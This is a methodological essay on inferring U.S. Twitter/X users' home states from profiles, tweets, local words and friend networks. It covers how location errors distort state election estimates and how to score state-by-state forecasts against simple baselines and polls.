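A language model can interpret a profile's location in context. For his 2024 polls of X users, Cerina asked a model which state each user lived in. It had to name a state or the District of Columbia, answer "USA" if the user gave no state, or reject users from elsewhere. He illustrates the data with a profile for Elon Musk whose location reads "Mars (soon), currently Austin, TX". Matching words against a list that includes small towns could place this user in Mars, Pennsylvania, while a model can easily identify the state as Texas. Cerina excluded users with no profile location because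 he considered having a model guess from their tweets less accurate and more expensive.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of tweets about ChatGPT, tested how much a model helps to locate users, although only by country. Looking up profile locations in OpenStreetMap, a public map database, was 87.4 percent accurate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was 96.4 percent accurate on the profiles where it identified a country. Accuracy fell to 82.65 percent when the researchers examined the whole profiles of 392 users to find out where they really came from.

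The difference between the last two figures matters more for a forecaster than the gain over the map lookup. A model can read "Chicago" correctly and still misplace a user who left years ago, and better reading cannot fix that error. The 82.65 percent may slightly understate accuracy, since the check was for country of origin and could have counted some emigrants as errors. But an account assigned to the wrong country is also assigned to the wrong state, so state accuracy cannot be higher than country accuracy for the same accounts.

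The model also needs a rule for profiles that name two places. In the ChatGPT study, it was instructed to use the first, so a profile that lists "NYC / LA" would be assigned to New York.

### Places that people mention

Many accounts have no usable profile location, but their tweets can help locate them. Khan and colleagues' rule, VotLocaDetect, uses a tweet's coordinates or place tag if it has either. Otherwise, it looks for place names in the user's profile and five most recent tweets, and gives priority to a place in the profile. If the profile names no place, it chooses the one mentioned most often in those tweets, and breaks ties by choosing the place in the latest tweet.

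The place a user mentions most may be the subject of their tweets rather than their home. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) lists origins, destinations and points of comparison among the things a mentioned place can be. If a woman in Oregon with an empty profile writes five tweets that mention Pennsylvania twice and Georgia once, VotLocaDetect assigns her to Pennsylvania. Khan and colleagues collected tweets until November 30, 2020, so their data include the weeks when people across the country were discussing the vote counts in those two states.

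VotLocaDetect had very different effects on the two groups that Khan and colleagues studied. They collected tweets with party hashtags, such as #TheDemocrats and #GOP, which a party's supporters or opponents could have used.

| Group | Located before | Located after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Democratic hashtags | 125,644 | 143,852 | 14% |
| Users of Republican hashtags | 405,675 | 618,391 | 52% |

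The rule assigned the state for about a third of the located Republican-hashtag users and an eighth of the located Democratic-hashtag users. Khan and colleagues do not report how many of these assignments were correct, though their state-by-state forecast depends on them.

Limiting which posts are searched can help. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a similar search on the discussion site Reddit that used only original posts and top-level comments, because replies to people who say where they live are much more likely to describe someone else's location. In a manual check, the method correctly classified 88 of 92 users (95.7 percent) as American or not. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent.

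### Local words

People also reveal where they live through words that are not place names. A program can learn from located users how often each word appears in each state and then apply Bayes' rule to a new user:

P(state | words) ∝ P(state) × P(word 1 | state) × P(word 2 | state) × …

The first term is the state's share of all users, and the others are the rates at which its users write each word. Suppose that Massachusetts has 2 percent of users and that they are ten times as likely as other Americans to write "red sox". One mention raises the probability that a user lives there from 2 percent to 17 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 67 percent. But local words tend to occur together, and someone who writes "red sox" is also likely to write "fenway". The formula treats these words as independent clues, which makes the program too confident.

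Methods that infer a user's home from the content and timing of tweets have been tested on states more directly than most others. In *Home Location Identification of Twitter Users*, Mahmud, Nichols and Drews (2014) report that earlier methods placed 24, 27 and 45 percent of users in the correct state. Their own method combined several classifiers, which used local words, place names and the hours when people tweeted. It reached 66 percent, and 70 percent after they removed users who seemed to be traveling.

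Even 66 percent is probably too high for a national sample. The test used 9,551 people in the 100 largest U.S. cities, so it included nobody from Wyoming or Vermont. Mahmud and colleagues collected geotagged tweets in each city until they had 100 users, and took that city as each user's home. A tourist who tweeted from Las Vegas counted as a resident, and a program that identified the tourist's real home would have been marked wrong.

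In *Text-Based Twitter User Geolocation Prediction*, Han, Cook and Baldwin (2014) improved the word lists by keeping only words whose use varies from place to place and discarding ones such as "today". By combining tweets with profile locations and time zones, they named the correct city for 49.1 percent of users worldwide. The median error was 9 kilometers, so half of the users were within 9 kilometers of the prediction, but the other half could have been on another continent. Neither figure gives the share of users assigned to the correct state.

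Language models can now use the same clues, along with photographs. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* lists road signs, storefronts and architecture among the visual details they can use. Like a geotag, though, a photograph may not show where someone lives, since people take many of their pictures on holiday.

Word-based placement is especially risky for election work. If the program learns that Texans write more about guns and Californians more about climate change, it will use political opinions to assign accounts to states. The program would then help create the differences between states that the forecaster measures.

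### Friends

If a user doesn't reveal their location, their friends' locations may help estimate it. One method that Jurgens and colleagues tested counts two users as friends if they have mentioned each other. It places a user at the geometric median of their friends' known locations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then repeats the process using the new estimates, so that locations spread through the network.

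Jurgens and colleagues ran nine such methods on a network of 15.2 million users around the world, and many performed much worse than their inventors had reported. They measured error by taking the error of each user's worst prediction, then the median across users. The most accurate method with wide coverage placed 60.6 percent of users, with a median worst error of 61 kilometers. Copying the location of a randomly chosen friend placed slightly more users, but with an error of 183 kilometers. They don't report how often the methods chose the right state, but an error of 61 kilometers could put a user from many of the big Northeastern cities in the wrong one.

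These results came from training on GPS positions. When the leading method was trained instead on profile locations matched against the long list of places, its error rose to 251 kilometers. The number of tweets that a trained model could place also fell by half every four months as Twitter's users changed, so a model trained during the primaries would be badly out of date by November.

Researchers disagree about how well friends' locations predict a user's own. Jurgens and colleagues cite several studies in which online friends tended to live near each other, while Leetaru and colleagues found that distance played a minimal role in whom Twitter users communicated with. The definition of a friend may explain some of the difference. Millions of people mention a president or a pop star who will never mention them back, and a rule that requires mentions in both directions excludes most of those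 pairs. Friends also tend to share political views, so placing accounts by their friends, like placing them by their words, may sort people partly by politics.

Recent studies mostly use friends as a last resort. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumors on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, describes a series of steps for assigning users to states, with a language model to interpret the text. Each source of evidence has a confidence score based on manual checks:

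| Source | Confidence score | Users placed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile data | 1.0 | 52,918 |
| Username | 0.9 | 1,772 |
| Phrases in posts | 0.6 | 369 |
| Places mentioned most often | 0.2 | 441 |
| Friends | 0.1 | 8,451 |

Together, these sources placed 33.6 percent of 190,445 users. The scores rank the sources but are not probabilities that a placement is correct. Counting place names, which VotLocaDetect does when a profile is empty, scored only 0.2. About 13 percent of the placements relied on the users' friends, the weakest source.

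*Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, reports much higher coverage on X, about 80 percent of users, using a similar sequence of profile, tweets and friends. It treats accounts with more than 1,000 followers separately because their audiences are national. Differences between the platforms and samples may explain much of the gap. High coverage is not a sign of quality, though, because any method can place nearly everyone if its standard of evidence is low enough.

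### Choosing one home state

A user with many geotags may have tweeted from several states. Jurgens and colleagues assigned a home only to users who had at least five geotagged tweets within 15 kilometers of each other and whose tweets had a median deviation of at most 30 kilometers. These conditions exclude frequent travelers, but only 2.6 percent of users met them. They can still assign the wrong state, because someone who lives in Camden, New Jersey, and works in Philadelphia can easily meet both.

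For a state forecast, it is better to find the state of each tweet first and then count the days an account tweeted from each state, rather than the number of tweets. For example, a man might post 35 geotagged tweets during one week in Florida and 25 on 20 different days in Ohio. Counting tweets would assign him to Florida, while counting days would assign him to Ohio, where he is much more likely to live. Giving more weight to evenings and nights would help with commuters.

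Averaging positions is riskier because the result can fall in a state the user never mentioned. *ISAAC* used the geometric median for users who had mentioned several places. If a user mentions New York twice and Los Angeles once, the median is New York, but if the user mentions each once, every point on the line between them is equally good, and a program that returns the midpoint will put the user in Kansas. This may be acceptable for finding a rough home area, which was *ISAAC*'s aim, but a state forecast would do better to leave such a user out.

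Students are hard to assign to a state even with perfect location data, because they may vote in either of two states. Their geotags show the college town for most of the year and their parents' home in summer. A forecaster can assign them to the state where they tweet in October, but this is a convention and doesn't establish where they vote.

Profile locations go out of date when users move without updating them. Han and colleagues tested their system on tweets from about a year after the training data and found a moderate fall in accuracy, mainly because the part that used profile locations had become less reliable. The parts that used tweet text and time zones lost little accuracy. Profiles do not show when a user last edited them, and Chuai and colleagues point out that X shows only the current entry. A forecaster who saves profiles at regular intervals can at least detect changes. Comparing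 profile locations with recent geotags, for the few users who have both, gives an estimate of how many entries are out of date.

False locations are the hardest to detect. Among the accounts their users had replied to, Chuai and colleagues identified 45,167 whose claimed and displayed locations were both in the United States and 2,745 whose locations did not match, about 6 percent of the two groups combined. That is not an estimate for X as a whole, since the accounts that political users reply to are not a random sample. The displayed location also gives only the country, so if someone in New Jersey writes "New York City" because it sounds better, every method that relies on the profile will assign that person to New York.

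## How misplaced accounts shift a state's estimate

When a method places a New Jersey resident in New York, an opinion from New Jersey enters New York's estimate. Many such errors turn each state's estimate into a weighted average of several states. Let *M*(*s*,*r*) be the share of accounts placed in state *s* whose owners live in state *r*, and let *p*(*r*) be a candidate's true support in *r*. The expected estimate for *s* is then

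estimate(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*,*r*) × *p*(*r*)

where the sum runs over every state *r*, including *s* itself. This holds only if misplacement is unrelated to stance, so that the New Jersey residents in the New York sample vote like New Jersey residents in general. The formula also leaves out every other error, such as misread tweets.

A shorter version works for a single state. If a share *m* of its accounts come from elsewhere, and support in those places averages *q*, then

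estimate = *p* + *m* × (*q* − *p*)

The error in a state's estimate therefore depends on how many accounts are misplaced and how differently their home states vote from the state they are assigned to. Misplacing accounts between states that vote alike does not harm the estimates.

### Three cases

Suppose that a Democrat has 30 percent support in a state with two candidates, and that a fifth of the accounts placed there come from states where her support averages 52 percent. Her estimated support is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 52 = 34.4 percent, which is 4.4 points too high. The error on the margin is twice as large, 8.8 points, but the Republican still leads easily in the estimate, so the forecast winner is correct.

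Now suppose her true support is 49.8 percent and only a tenth of the accounts come from such places. The estimate is 0.9 × 49.8 + 0.1 × 52 = 50.02 percent, so an error of 0.22 points is enough to predict the wrong winner.

The states' populations also affect the size of the shift. California has about 39 million people and Wyoming about 580,000. If people in both states are equally likely to have accounts, and a method places 0.2 percent of Californians in Wyoming and 80 percent of Wyoming residents correctly, the accounts placed in Wyoming represent 78,000 Californians and 464,000 Wyoming residents. About 14 percent of those accounts are Californian. If the Democrat has 26 percent support in Wyoming and 58 percent in California, the estimate for Wyoming is 30.6 percent.

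A method that wrongly places one in 500 Californians in Wyoming would look very accurate in a national test, but it could distort Wyoming's estimate. Errors in the other direction would hardly affect California's estimate, because even if all 116,000 misplaced Wyoming residents were assigned to California, they would make up 0.3 percent of its accounts.

### Blurred differences and flipped calls

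If every state has the same share *m* of misplaced accounts, and those accounts come from the country at large, the estimated difference between any two states is multiplied by 1 − *m*. With a fifth of accounts misplaced, states at 30 and 65 percent appear to be 28 points apart instead of 35. The correlation between the estimates and the results would not reveal this, because multiplying all the differences by the same number does not change it.

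An individual state's estimate can still move the other way. If 5 percent of the accounts placed in Virginia belonged to residents of the District of Columbia, where about 90 percent support the Democrat, a true Democratic share of 52 percent in Virginia would be estimated as 53.9 percent. But each estimate is an average of true values, so misplacing accounts among the states cannot make any estimate more Democratic than the most Democratic state or more Republican than the most Republican one.

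A call flips when *m* exceeds (50 − *p*)/(*q* − *p*). With misplaced accounts from places averaging 52 percent, the thresholds are:

| True support | Misplaced share needed to flip the call |
|---|---|
| 49.8% | 9% |
| 49% | 33% |
| 48% | 50% |
| 45% | 71% |
| 30% | 91% |

If the misplaced accounts come from places that favor the state's own winner, they cannot reverse the predicted winner, however large their share. Misplacement can therefore distort all fifty estimates but reverse the predicted winner in only one or two states, though these will be the states that decide a close election.

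### How much misplacement to expect

No published study appears to have measured how much misplaced accounts change an estimate of the vote. Researchers usually compare opinion on Twitter with an outside measure, which doesn't separate placement error from other errors. *After Sandy Hook Elementary* (2016) assigned a state to 38 percent of the gun control tweets it studied. Across 16 states, the share of tweets favoring gun control had a correlation of 0.51 with support for background checks in polls. Misplaced accounts may have weakened that correlation, but so may differences between people who tweet and people polled, or between gun control in general and background checks.

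Unexpected results are just as hard to interpret. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (2012) maps left-leaning tweets by profile location and shows far more in Utah than chance would explain. It suggests people in politically uniform states may turn to social media to express themselves. Misplaced accounts could also have contributed, and the map can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

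The best available comparison comes from telephone polling. A cellphone number shows where its owner got the phone, and people keep their numbers when they move, much as they leave old locations in their profiles. *Geographic Inaccuracy of Cellphone Samples* (Marken, Chattopadhyay and Cahn, 2019) found that 12.5 percent of respondents nationally in Gallup interviews from the first half of 2017 had a number from a state other than the one they lived in.

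| State | Numbers whose owners live elsewhere | Residents with a number from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Michigan | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Wisconsin | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| Pennsylvania | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Wyoming | 15.5% | 30.3% |
| Vermont | 24.8% | 14.1% |
| District of Columbia | 59.7% | 42.5% |

The middle column corresponds to *m*. In the example, an *m* of 9 percent would flip a state at 49.8 percent, and Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania are all above that. Small states tend to do worst, as the Wyoming calculation predicts, but their figures are rough. Wyoming's 15.5 percent could be anywhere from 9.8 to 23.5 percent.

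Pollsters have an easy remedy that forecasters using tweets lack. They can ask people where they live.

### When misplacement depends on stance

People assigned to the wrong state may vote differently from their neighbors. *Moving Without Changing Your Cellphone Number*, an analysis by Dost and McGeeney for the Pew Research Center, reports that people with out-of-state numbers were younger than those whose number matched their state and more likely to be college graduates (55 percent compared with 38 percent).

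The formula must then use support among the misplaced people themselves, instead of support in their home states. In the example of the state at 49.8 percent, a tenth of the accounts placed there belong elsewhere. If those people support the Democrat at 60 percent, while their home states average 52, the estimate rises to 50.82 percent. The error is nearly five times as large as it would be if they matched their home states' average.

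Weighting by age and education may not remove the difference. Chowdhury, Pierannunzi and colleagues (2018), in *Health Behaviors and Chronic Conditions of Movers*, adjusted for sex, age, race, education and marital status. People with out-of-state phone numbers were still 17 percent less likely to smoke and 23 percent less likely to report diabetes. Although the study measured health rather than voting, it gives reason to doubt that movers and stayers of the same age and education are alike.

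Estimates can also go wrong when every placement is correct, if one side's supporters reveal their location more often. Let *a* be the share of the Democrat's supporters whom a method can place, and *b* the share of the Republican's. Then

estimate = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the Democrat has 48 percent support in a state, and 44 percent of her supporters name their state in their profiles but only 40 percent of her opponent's do, her estimated support is 50.4 percent and the forecast wrongly shows her winning. The same gap would add 2.4 points to her support in an evenly divided state and 2.0 points in a state where she has 30 percent. Unlike ordinary misplacement, this bias is largest in close states. It also shifts every state's estimate in the same direction, so a forecaster could mistake it for a national swing.

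There is little evidence that one side's supporters share their location more often than the other's. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* reports no partisan bias in who left the location field blank, but gives no figures. It did find that 38.7 percent of right-leaning users mentioned their politics in their profiles, against 24.6 percent of left-leaning users. Ten years later, Pew Research Center's *Jobs, hobbies top the list* found the reverse in a sample of 1,021 adult users, where 7 percent of Democrats and 2 percent of Republicans used political language in their profiles. The samples are not comparable, since the earlier one consisted of people who used political hashtags. Still, a gap in location sharing measured at one election may not hold at the next.

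Foreign accounts fit the formula as one more place *r*, most of whose residents cannot vote. The Cipher Brief's *X’s Location Feature Exposes a Real Problem, but Does Not Fix It* (2025) describes an anti-Trump account that listed its location as Charlotte, North Carolina, but had connected through Nigeria's app store. Suppose that 49 percent of a state's voters support the Democrat and that 4 percent of the accounts placed there are foreign. If 80 percent of the foreign accounts favor her, the estimate rises to 50.24 percent and the predicted winner changes. If they split evenly, the estimate barely moves, to 49.04 percent.

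Chuai and colleagues found no distinctive partisan lean among such accounts overall, but those claiming a particular state could still lean heavily. In a sample of 1,000 accounts, 40 of them would be enough to produce the shift in the example above, and an organized group could make all 40 claim the same swing state. After X began showing where accounts are based, mismatched accounts with more right-leaning content cut their posting by 21.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for those with less, so the overall lean may have changed.

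### Reversing the mixture

A forecaster who knows how accounts were mixed can work backwards. For one state, rearranging the short formula gives

*p* = (estimate − *mq*) / (1 − *m*)

In the first case, (34.4 − 0.2 × 52)/0.8 gives the true 30 percent. Dividing by 0.8 also increases chance error by a quarter, so a standard error of 3 points becomes 3.75. Bringing it back to 3 points would take 56 percent more accounts.

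In practice *q* is unknown, because the other states' estimates are mixed as well. The forecaster has to solve for all the states at once by inverting the table of shares:

true support = *M*⁻¹ × estimates

In a hypothetical country with two states, A and B, 80 percent of the accounts placed in A are really from A and 20 percent are from B. Of the accounts placed in B, 5 percent are from A and 95 percent are from B. If a candidate's true support is 30 percent in A and 52 percent in B, the estimates will be 34.4 and 50.9 percent. Reversing the mixing gives A's support as about 1.27 times A's estimate minus 0.27 times B's. This correction increases chance error, because it magnifies the error in A's estimate and adds error from B's. If the two estimates have independent standard errors of 3 points, A's corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points.

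The standard error of the corrected share rises steeply as placement gets worse. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) derives the variance of that share (the square of its standard error) for a program that sorts items into two categories. The formula includes division by (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)², where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the program's accuracy on each category. If both are 90 percent, the divisor is 0.64. At 70 percent it is 0.16, and at 50 percent, where the program is only guessing, it is zero and no correction is possible.

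*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies this correction to a model that classified speakers at city council meetings as officials or members of the public. The model correctly labeled 77.7 percent of the public speakers and mislabeled 5.9 percent of officials as public. The correction subtracts 0.059 from the observed share of public speakers and divides the result by 0.718. This reversed the shrinkage and widened the differences between the cities, with an observed difference of 10 points becoming about 14.

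Estimating *M* for the states is much harder because, with the District of Columbia, there are 51 places and 2,601 pairs of placed and true state. *M* also changes whenever the mix of accounts changes. If Californians tweet more in October, they will make up a larger share of the accounts placed in Wyoming, even though the method is no worse. The share of each state's residents that a method places in each other state should be steadier. A forecaster can measure those shares on test accounts instead, then use them to correct the counts of each candidate's supporters.

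Meertens and colleagues compared similar options and found that a correction based on the true makeup of each assigned category worked better when the test items were a random sample of the current population. If the population's mix had shifted since the test, that correction left a bias that a larger test could not remove. When classification was 90 percent accurate for both categories, the correction missed at least 36 percent of the shift.

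Counting misplaced accounts requires a set of accounts whose owners' homes are known, and voter records are an obvious source. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) uses 950,000 Twitter users matched to voter files. But the matching can hide the errors the forecaster wants to count. In *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (2021), an account matches a voter only if the name and the stated city or state agree. Someone who moved from Ohio to Texas, registered there and left "Ohio" in their profile will usually have no match, so a method that locates users by their profiles would look almost perfect when tested on the matched accounts.

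Pew's sample avoids this problem because it came from a panel recruited by residential address, regardless of what people wrote in their profiles. But a sample of 1,021 users would include about two from Wyoming.

Even a perfect *M* would correct only misplacement unrelated to stance. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes a simulation in which a program's mistakes depended on the outcome under study. The uncorrected estimate had the opposite sign from the true value, and the methods that corrected it required data on the outcome. A forecaster would therefore need test accounts whose home and preferred candidate are both known.

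### Coverage against accuracy

Forecasters can leave out accounts with doubtful locations instead of correcting them. *Epitweetr*, a program that looks for health threats in tweets, scores each location it finds. In a test on 1,200 tweets, it found the correct location below national level for 25.9 percent. Dropping tweets with low scores left 804 and raised the figure to 35.2 percent. Only 28 of the 396 discarded tweets had been correctly located, but most of the remaining tweets still had wrong or missing locations.

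Strict rules help with profile locations too. Huang and Carley studied 2.7 million users worldwide who had both a recognizable profile location and an accurate geotag. For 41 percent, the profile location was more than 100 miles from the user's closest geotag. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) used only profiles in two common formats, a city name alone or a city with a two-letter state code. These locations agreed with GPS positions in the overwhelming majority of cases. The strict formats probably explain much of the difference, though Huang and Carley's users also came from many more countries.

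How strict the rule for placing accounts should be depends on the size of the collection. Suppose a loose rule places four times as many accounts as a strict one but misplaces 15 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for the strict rule. Suppose also that support differs by 10 points between the state and the places the misplaced accounts come from. The total error below is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared chance error.

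| Collection and rule | Accounts placed | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, strict | 400 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Small, loose | 1,600 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Large, strict | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Large, loose | 16,000 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

When there are few accounts, most of the error comes from chance, so the loose rule gives the better estimate. The strict rule is better with ten times as many accounts, because the extra accounts reduce chance error but not bias.

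Splitting doubtful accounts between two states can get the account totals right, but it doesn't solve the problem. For example, dividing each "Kansas City" profile between Missouri and Kansas gives both states the same mix of opinions from those profiles.

A strict rule can introduce its own bias if it drops some kinds of voter more than others. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025), a county-level dataset built from tweets, uses the center of a place tag's bounding box as the tweet's position. The possible error is larger in sparsely populated areas. For work that needs precise positions, the dataset's guidance suggests excluding the least certain tweets or giving them less weight.

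Dropping tweets with large location boxes could remove rural voters from a state forecast. In a hypothetical state, 60 percent of users live in cities, where 60 percent support the Democrat, and the rest live in rural areas, where 35 percent do. Her true support is 50 percent, but a rule that keeps 90 percent of city users and 60 percent of rural users would raise the estimate to 52.3 percent. A forecaster could avoid much of that loss by dropping only tweets whose boxes cross a state border, since even a box covering half of Wyoming still identifies the state.

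## How to score a set of state calls

A forecaster who correctly calls 45 of the 51 contests in the states and the District of Columbia has a hit rate of 88 percent, but anyone could have matched that in 2024 by predicting the same winners as in 2020.

Most states are easy to call. In 2024, the 44 contests outside the seven swing states (43 states and Washington, D.C.) all went to the party that had won them in 2020. A forecaster who called those 44 correctly and tossed a coin for each of the other seven would have averaged 47.5 correct calls out of 51, or 93 percent. Giving all seven to Kamala Harris would have scored 86 percent despite predicting the wrong president.

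Claims about congressional elections have the same weakness. Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, in *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, cite Facebook's announcement that it had picked the winners of 74 percent of House races and 81 percent of Senate races in 2010. Incumbents won 84.5 percent of the races they entered that year, even though it was a bad year for them. Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (2013) puts the House re-election rate above 90 percent in 19 of the previous 23 elections.

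### Two simple rules to beat

The no-change baseline is the forecast that every state votes for the same party as last time. Anyone can work out its score from official results such as the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*. Uniform swing, the second rule, moves every state's margin by the same number of points:

predicted margin = state's last margin + (national margin now − last national margin)

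| Election | States that changed party | Right calls, no change | Right calls, uniform swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Indiana, North Carolina | 49 | 50 |
| 2016 | Florida, Iowa, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 45 | 46 |
| 2020 | Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 46 | 48 |
| 2024 | Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 45 | 51 |

The no-change baseline names the wrong president in three of these four elections, despite never scoring below 88 percent.

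Joe Biden won the national vote by 4.45 points in 2020, and Donald Trump won it by 1.48 in 2024, a swing of 5.93 points. Biden had won the six states that changed party by between 0.2 and 2.8 points, so a uniform swing of that size turns them all Republican. His next narrowest win was in Minnesota, by 7.1 points, and the same swing correctly leaves it Democratic.

The uniform-swing column uses the true national result, which a forecaster would have to estimate before the vote. In 2024 a rough estimate would have been enough, because any figure from a Harris lead of 1.6 points to a Trump lead of 2.6 gives the same 51 correct calls.

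The uniform-swing rule can call states correctly even when the swing varies from state to state. State figures from Akashic, based on returns compiled at MIT, show a move toward Trump of 8.1 points in Texas and 1.0 in Washington. The rule correctly calls Wisconsin for Trump, but it puts him 5.3 points ahead and he won by 0.9.

The two rules can also serve as baselines for vote shares. Choy, Cheong and colleagues (2012), in *US Presidential Election 2012 Prediction using Census Corrected Twitter Model*, list Obama's share of the two-party vote in every state for 2008 and for 2012, the latter from early counts. Repeating the 2008 shares gives an average error of 2.75 points. Lowering them all by 1.7 points, the national change, reduces the error to about 1.8. With a forecast that underestimated Obama's national share by 1.6 points, the average error would still have been 1.9.

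### Measures other than the hit rate

Take five imaginary states of equal size. The margins are the Democrat's lead in points, and East, West and South are swing states.

| State | Last margin | Forecast margin | Forecast chance of a Democratic win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +30 | +26 | 99% | +27 |
| East | +4 | +3 | 70% | −1 |
| West | +1 | −2 | 30% | −3 |
| South | −5 | −4 | 20% | −8 |
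| Plains | −25 | −29 | 1% | −26 |

The forecast and the two simple rules score as follows:

| Measure | Forecast | No change | Uniform swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Hit rate in swing states | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The forecast missed by 1, 4, 1, 4 and 3 points, so its mean absolute error is 2.6. To get the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, the scorer squares the misses, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring gives large misses more weight. A forecast that was perfect in four states and 13 points off in the fifth would also have a mean absolute error of 2.6, but an RMSE of 5.8.

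Some studies report the error on one candidate's share of the vote, and others report the error on the margin between candidates. In a two-way race the share error is half the margin error, so a reader has to check which one each paper uses before comparing them.

Error measures reveal lucky calls that a hit rate counts as successes. Metaxas and colleagues found that counting tweets picked the right winner in Kentucky's 2010 Senate race, but with an error of 39.6 points on each candidate's share. In California's race that year, a method using a word list picked the wrong winner, but with an error of 6.3 points.

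Forecasts that give probabilities should be scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the Democrat won, 0 if not), averaged over the states. East contributes 0.7² = 0.49, and the average is 0.12. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Safe states make this score look better too. For the three swing states alone it is 0.21, barely better than always saying 50 percent.

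If a forecaster gives a range for each state's margin, the ranges should contain the results as often as the forecaster says they will. If the forecast in the example came with 95 percent intervals of 3.5 points either way, the results in East and South would fall outside them. The intervals would then cover three of the five states, or 60 percent, which suggests that they are too narrow, although five states are too few to be sure.

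Correlation is the easiest measure to misuse. The forecast margins have a correlation of 0.99 with the results, mostly because North is very Democratic and Plains very Republican, which was already known. A better test is to correlate the *change* that the forecaster predicted in each state with the change that occurred. Here that correlation is −0.40, because the forecaster expected the Democrat to lose the most ground in North and Plains, but she lost the most in East and West. Uniform swing predicts the same change in every state, so a forecast from located tweets needs a clearly positive correlation on this test to show that the locations added useful information.

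### Why 51 calls are not 51 tests

A forecaster's errors tend to favor the same candidate in many states at once. *Predicting 2016 State Presidential Election Results with a National Tracking Poll* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017) lists HuffPost Pollster's final polling averages in 14 battleground states. The averages were too favorable to Clinton in 11 states, exact in two, and too favorable to Trump by 0.3 points in Nevada. If each miss had been an independent coin toss, a split this lopsided would occur about six times in a thousand. HuffPost wrongly called five states that year, Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all for Clinton.

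A standard formula shows how much information shared errors leave. If the errors in any two of *n* states have a correlation of *r*, the average error over those states is as uncertain as the average of this many independent ones:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors in 51 contests have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the contests are equivalent to only about two independent ones (51/26). A method that happens to lean two points toward the candidate the polls underestimated will look accurate in every close state at once, and may fail in all of them four years later.

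The only way to tell whether a method is reliable is to test it on several elections. Metaxas and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to pick congressional winners from Google searches. In its best group of races, it picked 81 percent of winners correctly in 2008 but 34 percent in the same group in 2010.

### What polls achieve

A forecast from tweets should also be compared with polls. The best-documented record is for 2016. Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, of the polling firm Langer Research Associates, had 9,485 interviews from a national tracking poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. The median state had 133 respondents and Alaska had six, far too few to estimate each state separately.

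Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). A statistical model estimates how likely each kind of person is to vote and whom they prefer. Its estimate for Hispanic men in Oregon, for example, draws on data from Hispanic men elsewhere and from other Oregonians. They applied the estimates to 10,200 groups, defined by state, sex, age, race and education, and weighted each group by its census size and estimated turnout to get state totals.

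| 2016 forecast | Right calls of 51 | RMSE of the margin in 14 battleground states |
|---|---|---|
| Langer Research, MRP | 50 | 2.5 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 46 | 3.9 |
| HuffPost | 46 | 4.5 |
| Daily Kos | 46 | 4.7 |
| YouGov, MRP | 43 | 5.5 |
| Uniform swing | 46 | 6.0 |
| No change | 45 | 7.0 |

The three poll aggregators called only as many states correctly as uniform swing did, and YouGov called fewer than copying the 2012 map would have. All five poll-based forecasts, however, had smaller errors than both simple rules. Error size is more informative than the number of correct calls because it does not depend on which side of zero a tiny margin fell.

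Langer's model missed only Michigan, where it had Clinton ahead by 0.5 points. Its error in Iowa was 4.4 points, but Trump's lead there was large enough that the call was still right. Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer themselves attribute missing only one state to chance.

The result also has some of the weaknesses that critics find in Twitter studies. Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer did not release their calls before the vote, and do not claim to have predicted the election publicly. They made small changes to the model after the vote. They also report that leaving out the first four days of interviews would have given 51 right calls, which shows how easily a researcher could get a perfect score after the fact. Kiewiet de Jonge, Langer and Sinozich published a later version, *Predicting State Presidential Election Results Using National Tracking Polls*, in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

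Much of the accuracy came from information other than the interviews. With individual demographics, region and state, but no facts about each state's past vote or population, the model made 45 correct calls. Adding each state's 2012 vote raised this to 47, and adding the shares of Black, Hispanic and white evangelical residents raised it to 50. A tweet-based model that includes the last election's result benefits in the same way, so you can't tell much from its score about what the tweets add until you compare it with the score of the same model without tweets.

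The approach made 47 correct calls when applied to the 2000 election, 48 for 2004, 47 for 2008 and 49 for 2012. The no-change baseline would have matched it in 2004 and 2012, but would have made only 40 correct calls in 2000 and 42 in 2008. The value of a given hit rate therefore depends on how well the baseline did that year.

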